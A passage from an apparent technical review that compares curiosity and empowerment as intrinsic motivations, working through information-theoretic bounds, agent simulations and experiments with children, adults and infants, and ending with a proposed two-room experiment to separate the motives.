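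A large Ω does not mean that the objectives disagree, so Csaky's description of it as "the exact obstruction" to replacing one objective with another is too strong, even though the bound is tight in the worst case. Adding an option with three switches, each 95 per cent likely to have normal wiring, raises Ω to 1.725 bits but reduces the loss to zero, because the three switches are best for both learning and influence.

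Csaky then built four small tasks in which an objective fails to capture what the designer wanted, and computed the exact best behaviour for each objective. In each task, the agent is meant to find out a hidden 4-bit string. An agent that knows nothing about the string guesses it correctly one time in sixteen.

| Task | Objective | Success | Bits still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 8 irrelevant bits or inspect the string | Empowerment | 6.2% | 4 |
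| Reach a sensor before using it | Information gain one step ahead | 6.2% | 4 |
| Inspect the string or overwrite the target | Accuracy of the final prediction | 6.2% | 4 |
| Learn a coarse part of the string or all of it | Reward for the coarse part | 25% | 2 |

The first task is a clear case against unrestricted empowerment. An agent maximizing it would choose eight bits of control over something irrelevant instead of inspecting the string, and enlarging the irrelevant part would strengthen that preference.

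The second task is weaker evidence against curiosity. No first action gives any immediate information, so an agent that looks one step ahead is indifferent, and the 6.2 per cent success rate depends on it then making the wrong choice. Csaky's task has two first actions, one of which leads to the sensor. An agent that broke the tie at random would reach the sensor half the time and succeed in about 53 per cent of cases. One that looked two steps ahead would foresee gaining 4 bits of information from the sensor and always succeed. Csaky concedes that active inference with a long enough horizon can match the draft's own method on some of these tasks. Short-sightedness thus hurts curiosity in the same way as it hurts empowerment, because the agent misses an action whose benefit comes only later.

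Csaky's own method, Bridge-Gap Pursuit, succeeds every time and leaves no uncertainty. It rewards the agent for reducing a weighted sum of shortfalls, including uncertainty about Q, lack of control over the conditions for sensing, and lack of control over whatever matters for the task. It also penalizes control over irrelevant things. The perfect scores show that these terms cover the four failures, but not that the method would identify what matters without being told, because the designer supplies Q and the tasks come with a complete model. Csaky lists both as limitations.

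### Plasticity

Control over observations and learning from them seem to pull against each other in another way, because the same observation cannot be both entirely the agent's doing and entirely news. Abel and colleagues prove a result of this kind, though for a quantity that differs from information gain. For n steps, each with an action followed by an observation, plasticity (the influence of an agent's observations on its later actions) is

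I(O₁,…,Oₙ → A₁,…,Aₙ) = Σᵢ I(O₁,…,Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁,…,Aᵢ₋₁)

Plasticity is positive exactly when, at some step, past observations help predict the next action. An agent that always does the same thing or follows a fixed random schedule has no plasticity.

Plasticity mirrors empowerment because the definitions treat the agent and its environment alike. The agent turns a history into an action and the environment turns a history into an observation, so swapping the labels "action" and "observation" swaps their roles. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so Bob's plasticity is Alice's empowerment over him. An environment that doesn't respond to an agent's actions has no plasticity, so no agent can have empowerment in it.

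The tension between the two arises because, over the same n steps, the directed information in the two directions adds up to the mutual information between actions and observations, which cannot exceed the entropy of either:

I(A→O) + I(O→A) = I(A;O) ≤ n · min(log₂|𝒜|, log₂|𝒪|)

Here |𝒜| and |𝒪| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. (Abel and colleagues print the bound with b − a steps, but the interval from a to b contains b − a + 1. Without the extra step, a single press of a perfect switch would break the bound.) Suppose an agent has two actions and observes a lamp for ten steps. If it sets the lamp at random at each step, it has 10 bits of influence and no plasticity. If the lamp flashes at random and the agent copies each flash with its next action, it has no influence and 9 bits of plasticity, because its first action comes before the first flash. Csaky adds that if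 everything between agent and world passes through an interface that can carry only a limited number of bits, influence and plasticity together cannot exceed that number.

This limits only what an agent actually does, because Abel and colleagues use "empowerment", for a single agent, to mean the information that actually flows from its actions. Suppose someone has a lamp with a perfect switch and always sets it to match the last flash of a second, random lamp. Their actions depend entirely on what they see, so they have 1 bit of plasticity per step and no influence by this measure. But they could set the lamp any way they liked, so their empowerment in the classical sense is still 1 bit. The theorem therefore allows an agent to have full plasticity and full classical empowerment at once.

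Plasticity is not a measure of learning either. Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and a fair coin decides whether the light is on. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely. A mouse that watches the light in the coin room and never reacts has no plasticity, however much it learns about the coin, even though they describe that room as the best one for plasticity. The number of possible actions also limits plasticity. A reader who takes in 10 bits from a page but has only two possible actions can have at most 1 bit of plasticity in the next action.

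An agent can also have plasticity without learning. Suppose the coin is glued heads up and the sensor is right half the time, so its readings are pure noise, and the agent knows all this. If the agent presses one of two buttons to match each reading, it has 1 bit of plasticity per press but learns nothing about the coin or the sensor.

Another difference is that information gain depends on the agent's beliefs, while plasticity depends on the environment's actual probabilities. Abel and colleagues show that plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment, because the agent's past actions determine everything it has seen. Once the pages in the archive are printed, a reader who stands up at every 1 and sits down at every 0 has no plasticity, even though they expected to learn 10 bits.

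Lucas and Precup calculated how an agent would behave if it maximized plasticity. In a world with two states, the agent settled on one fixed action for each state. This gave it about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no influence, since anyone who knew the state also knew the action. In a larger grid, it could cross a bridge to a room where it moved as it chose, or to one where every action sent it to a random square. It went to the random room. An agent that seeks state information gain would also have a reason to go there, but one that seeks parameter information gain would no longer have a reason once it had learned that its moves there were random.

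Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures how observations affect the agent's internal state instead of its actions. This variant would count what a motionless reader remembers from a book. It would also count a memorized list of readings from the broken sensor, which contains no information about the coin.

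## Experiments that compare curiosity with the pursuit of control

An experiment can show whether an agent is driven by curiosity or by a desire for control only if the two motives would lead it to choose differently. Few experiments meet this condition. In many environments, the agent learns most in the same place where it has the most influence, and in others, food or danger determines its choice.

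### Two agents and one food source

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote ran active inference and empowerment agents in the same partly hidden world, a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step uses 1 unit of energy, a meal provides 15, and the agent can store up to 30. At zero energy it can no longer move. Each source switches between full and empty with probability 0.2 per step. The agent always knows its position and energy, but can see whether a source has food only while standing on it.

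The active inference agent preferred all combinations of position and energy equally, except that it gave zero energy a probability of one in a million. The empowerment agent had no preferences. It went where its five-step empowerment was highest, measured as its influence over its position, energy and food readings after the fifth step.

The active inference agent and the empowerment agent both settled near a single source. At its most decisive setting, the active inference agent spent 99.8 per cent of its time at one source and survived for 4,883 steps on average. The empowerment agent explored a little around its source. A third agent, which followed the maximum occupancy principle, travelled between the sources about 13 times per thousand steps.

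Curiosity alone would keep an agent at one source. After a look, the agent is 80 per cent sure of what it will see next, so it expects to learn h(0.2) = 0.722 bits from each further look. The other source is eight steps away. In that time, an agent that stays put expects to learn 5.8 bits, while one that makes the journey learns nothing for seven steps and then at most 1 bit.

The preference against zero energy has the same effect. An agent that starts with a full store and waits at a source starves only if the source stays empty for about 30 steps in a row.

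The empowerment agent has a different reason to be near a food source. If only position counted, it would prefer the centre, from which it can reach all 25 cells in five steps (4.64 bits), to a corner, from which it can reach 19 (4.25 bits). Energy presumably offsets this difference. Near a source, the agent's final energy depends on how often its route crosses the food, and different energy levels count as different outcomes. An agent with no energy cannot move, so its empowerment is zero. This gives it a reason to avoid starving even if it has no built-in preference against it. Seeing the food adds nothing to its empowerment, because it can't affect whether the food is there.

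The source therefore provides information, energy and freedom of movement, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of them attracts an agent. It would help to move the food sensors to a third corner, because a curious agent would then have to leave the food to look at the sensors, while this empowerment agent would have no reason to go there.

The agents' settings also affect the result. With a horizon of five steps, an empowerment agent at one source cannot include the other in its calculation. Ten steps would be enough, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote judged that this would take too much computation. Whether the active inference agent stays at one source depends on how strongly it favours actions with better scores. With the most random setting, it visited most of the grid but survived for only 539 steps on average. With a less random setting, its choices still varied a good deal when it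 had plenty of energy, but it reached the second source in only 5 per cent of runs.

The ambiguity term in expected free energy is also a poor measure of curiosity in this task. Ambiguity is 1 bit lower at a source than elsewhere, however much the agent already knows about the food, so the term gives a fixed bonus for being there. The agent's uncertainty about the food affects the risk term instead, which is lower when the agent can't predict its next energy level.

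Mylonas and Moreno-Bote found the same pattern in a version where visits are supposed to deplete the food. But with the parameter values they list, a source is as likely to run out during a visit as at any other time, so the two versions are identical unless one of those values is a misprint.

### Worlds with nothing hidden

An earlier paper, *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023), compared the same three kinds of agent on two tasks without hidden states, moving around a grid world and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The empowerment and active inference agents both kept to a small set of states and actions, while the maximum occupancy agent wandered around the grid and swung the pole as if dancing.

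*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes similar simulations in more detail. The empowerment agent in the grid alternated between the middle of a room, where it could reach the most cells, and the food. In the pole simulation, it favoured the upright position, where small pushes lead to very different results because the pole is unstable. The active inference agent minimized only the divergence between the states it predicted and the states it preferred. The paper proves that, in a deterministic world with an endless discounted future, this agent behaves exactly like one that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive.

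Kiefer calls the 2023 comparison a toy problem, but its small size matters less than the fact that the agent has nothing to learn. The world is deterministic and the agent knows and sees it completely, so ambiguity and epistemic value are both zero. A larger experiment of this kind would still compare empowerment with a wish to survive, not with curiosity.

### Ice and lava

The agents in *From Curiosity to Competence* could see their position in a grid world but had to learn how the world worked. Some cells held lava, which killed the agent, and others held ice, on which it slid unpredictably. The agent started in a corner room with a narrow exit between walls and lava. It could reach the largest area by a shortcut across ice or by a longer, reliable route.

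Over 10,000 steps, the agent that sought information gain about the rules discovered the most states, but it died often because it kept returning to the ice and slipping into the lava. The agent that sought one-step empowerment stayed at its starting position and never died. An agent that sought the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it couldn't control its movements there.

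This experiment separates the two motives much better than the food-source experiment, because the agents received no food and behaved in opposite ways. However, the empowerment agent calculated empowerment from its own model, which initially treated every result of an untried action as equally likely. Unfamiliar cells therefore seemed to offer no control, and familiar ones seemed better, so the experiment does not show that the starting position had the highest empowerment. In a second simulation, with agents that learned from images, the empowerment agent explored its whole starting room but never got through the exit.

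The lava also makes the result harder to interpret. Ice was both hard to control and dangerous, so an agent that merely disliked dying would have avoided it too. An experiment with harmless ice would remove this problem.

Other work measures empowerment in active inference agents instead of using it as the objective of a competing agent. *Active Inference* does this in a T-maze to rate the agency of different versions of an agent. A high score shows that an agent has influence, but not that the agent was seeking it.

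### People playing without a goal

Researchers cannot program a person's motives, so they infer them from choices. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues analysed how 29,493 people played the online game Little Alchemy 2 in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023). Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and make new elements by combining two at a time. There are 720 elements to find, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The game gives no external reward, yet the average player tried 158 combinations.

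Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help to make. Combining life with clay makes "human", which leads to 83 more elements, while combining life with space makes "alien", which leads to only one. In place of curiosity, they used a bonus for elements the player had rarely tried:

U = √(log T / (t + 1))

where T is the number of combinations tried so far and t is how often the player has used the element. Because players don't know the rules in advance, the researchers used neural networks to estimate which combinations would seem promising to someone who knows what the words mean.

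They then tested how well each score distinguished players' chosen combinations from random alternatives. Both scores helped, with a coefficient of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for the bonus. Players were also more likely to continue after discovering elements with high empowerment.

A simpler explanation is that players want their combinations to work, since a failed combination has no empowerment. Brändle and colleagues checked this by comparing successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failed choices only with failed ones. Empowerment still predicted what players chose, but with a coefficient of just 0.08.

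The comparison with curiosity is less conclusive, because the bonus for rarely used elements is not expected information gain. A random combination works 1.3 per cent of the time, so trying one provides only about 0.10 bits about whether it works, compared with 1 bit for a combination that the player thinks has a 50 per cent chance. A curious player would therefore also favour plausible combinations over ones that will almost certainly fail, and the bonus does not reward this. Brändle and colleagues also report that their method could not fully distinguish the bonus from random exploration. Their data are good evidence that people care about what an element will let them make, but weaker evidence that they care about this more than about learning.

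Brändle and colleagues also paid people to play two smaller games with the same underlying rules. One kept the familiar names and pictures, and the other had scrambled pictures and meaningless names. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 among the 97 players of the first game and −0.05 among the 98 players of the second, while the coefficient for the bonus was 0.09 in both. They conclude that removing the meanings eliminates the drive for empowerment. But players who wanted control just as much could have behaved the same way. A player who has no idea where any element might lead would expect about the same empowerment from each, so empowerment couldn't guide the choice.

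Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, expanded a 2023 workshop paper by Du and co-workers. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. Players could gather food, cut wood, make tools and fight monsters, but nobody told them what to aim for. The researchers recorded how far each player got and calculated three quantities from the recorded actions:

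- the entropy of the states the player visited;
- information gain, based on how rarely the player had tried each action in each state;
- empowerment, calculated from the results the player had seen and added up over all states.

Adults who achieved more in the game scored higher on entropy, information gain and empowerment, while children who achieved more scored higher only on entropy and empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children tried as many things as adults but chose more actions that had no effect. Over time, information gain per game fell, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, and empowerment rose steadily.

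These correlations don't show what the players wanted. The measure of empowerment treats the results of untried actions as random, so it can rise simply because a player has tried more actions and found their results reliable. For example, an artificial agent trained to seek novelty ended up with a higher empowerment score than the children, although nobody had rewarded it for control. Lidayan and colleagues did not train an agent to seek empowerment, because it would have taken too much computation, so their study can't show how such an agent would have behaved differently.

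### Children, infants and the machines they control

A machine built for the purpose makes the motives easier to separate. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, showed 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults three machines that turn one star into another. Each machine had small, medium and large slots. One always produced the same size of star, another produced a star that matched the size of the slot, and the third produced a star of random size. After watching each machine nine times and completing some tasks, participants said which machine they would keep to "work to make new things" and which to play with.

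| Machine | Empowerment (bits) | Unpredictability of each star (bits) | Children: work / play | Adults: work / play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same size | 0 | 0 | 31% / 34% | 18% / 21% |
| Size matches the slot | 1.58 | 0 | 49% / 31% | 75% / 59% |
| Random size | 0 | 1.58 | 20% / 35% | 7% / 20% |

(The bits assume three slots and three equally likely sizes. Some of the percentages come from the test statistics in the article, which also show that its figure of 66.7 per cent for adults who chose the random machine for work should be 6.67.)

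The choice of slot makes no difference to the first machine's stars, so the machine is predictable but gives no control, although Yiu and colleagues call it "purely controllable". The other two machines are a better test, because they produce the same variety of stars but only one lets the user decide which stars appear. Adults choosing a machine to play with preferred control by three to one. Children were evenly divided among all three machines, as they would be if they had no preference or were guessing.

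Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work. The word "work" may explain much of this difference, since someone who has to make particular things needs a machine they can control. Participants might also have chosen the random machine because they enjoyed not knowing what would come out, which corresponds to state information gain, or because they suspected a hidden pattern after only nine examples, which corresponds to parameter information gain.

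In the other tasks, participants had to make something specific, such as an extra-small star, and 46 per cent of children and 81 per cent of adults picked the right slot. In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults used machines that controlled either the size or the brightness of a star, and most chose the right machine for the change they had to make. These tasks show that children can recognize control and use it, but the experimenters set the goal.

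Yiu and colleagues argue that a more accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment, and that seeking empowerment leads to a more accurate model. Much of what people learn about machines fits this claim, but learning how often the random machine makes large stars would not give a child any control over them.

*Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability* (Raab, Foord and colleagues, 2022) separated control from predictability even more carefully. Ninety people aged 8 to 25 chose planes that flew between three islands. One pilot flew to an island that depended on the colour of the chosen plane, and the other followed a fixed route whatever the participant chose. The pilots swapped without warning, so participants had to work out who was flying. Both pilots followed their rules equally often, either 90 or 80 per cent of the time, so the flights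 were equally predictable for someone who knew the rules and the pilot. At 90 per cent, a choice between two planes gives 0.667 bits of empowerment with the pilot who responds to colour and none with the other.

On each trial, only one of the two planes could show which pilot was flying, because the other would go to the same island with either pilot. A participant who considers both pilots equally likely can expect to gain 0.667 bits about the pilot from the informative plane and none from the other. Older participants chose the informative plane more systematically, while younger ones relied more on random exploration. This difference was partly due to working memory. Children could still tell the two situations apart, though less accurately. Participants expected a bonus for accurate answers, so the experiment measured how well they could detect control, not whether they wanted it.

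Infants respond to control long before anyone can give them instructions. Yiu and colleagues recount experiments from the 1970s in which Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib. Three-month-old babies learned to kick to move it. In related experiments, babies kept acting after they had stopped watching the result, apart from a brief glance to check. They also smiled and cooed when they caused the movement, but not when it happened independently of their actions. Learning seems a poor explanation for why babies kept acting after they stopped watching, because they already knew what would happen.

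Other infant behaviour fits both motives. In a 2023 study that Yiu and colleagues cite, babies alternated between kicking and lying still. A baby who always kicks transmits no information through its actions, so alternating increases its influence in the technical sense. But alternating is also the obvious way to test whether the mobile moves without kicking.

When experimenters disconnect the mobile, babies often kick harder for a while before they give up. Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, simulated this "extinction burst" with a model that estimates how much each limb affects the mobile and becomes more active when a result is unexpected. The simulation leaves open whether the burst is an attempt to regain control or a test of whether control is gone.

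Xu and Triesch also tested a rival model that looks for actions that make results less uncertain. It failed when an action made the result more uncertain. Empowerment doesn't have this weakness. Pushing the door that opens half the time makes the result less certain than leaving it alone, yet the choice between the two still gives 0.322 bits of empowerment.

### A design that separates the motives

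A clean test would offer a choice like the one between the archive and the control panel. Suppose an agent can visit either of two rooms, each with three lamps and three buttons that spring back after use. In the control room, each lamp lights up if the agent presses its button and stays dark otherwise. In the viewing room, the buttons do nothing and a random device sets the lamps before each visit. The agent knows all this, and what it sees in one room is useless in the other.

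| Room | Expected learning for a given plan (bits) | Empowerment over the lamps (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Control room | 0 | 3 |
| Viewing room | 3 | 0 |

Food, payment, danger and travelling time must be the same for both rooms, and the agent must have no preference among the patterns or between the rooms. An agent that seeks empowerment then always chooses the control room. An active inference agent gives each plan for the viewing room an expected free energy 3 bits lower than each plan for the control room. Each viewing room plan is therefore eight times as probable as each control room plan, and the agent goes to the viewing room 8/9 of the time.

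Without the useless buttons, the viewing room would offer only one plan, while the control room offers eight. The active inference agent would then visit both rooms equally often, although it would be just as curious as before. The buttons have to spring back because a switch that stayed up or down would give the agent something to control.

A single choice between rooms could still reflect some unnoticed preference, so the experimenter should vary the number of randomly set lamps and the number of working buttons separately. The number of randomly set lamps should affect how often a curious agent goes to the viewing room, and the number of working buttons should affect how often an agent that wants control goes to the control room. An agent with both motives would respond to both numbers, and the size of each response would show how strong each motive is.

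The viewing room can also distinguish the two kinds of curiosity. Suppose each lamp has a fixed but unknown probability of being lit. An agent with uniform priors expects to gain 0.84 bits about the three probabilities from its first visit. If it is rewarded only for learning these probabilities, it will have less reason to return as it learns them, while an agent rewarded for learning the current state of the lamps will keep returning.

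With people, the main difficulty is making sure they have nothing left to learn in the control room. They would need to practise until they could predict every pattern, and then visit the rooms repeatedly instead of answering one question about which room they would keep. Some people may like certain patterns more than others, so the viewing room could replay the patterns that other participants had made in the control room. Everyone would then see similar lights in both rooms, though the viewing room would offer slightly less than 3 bits if some patterns were more popular than others.
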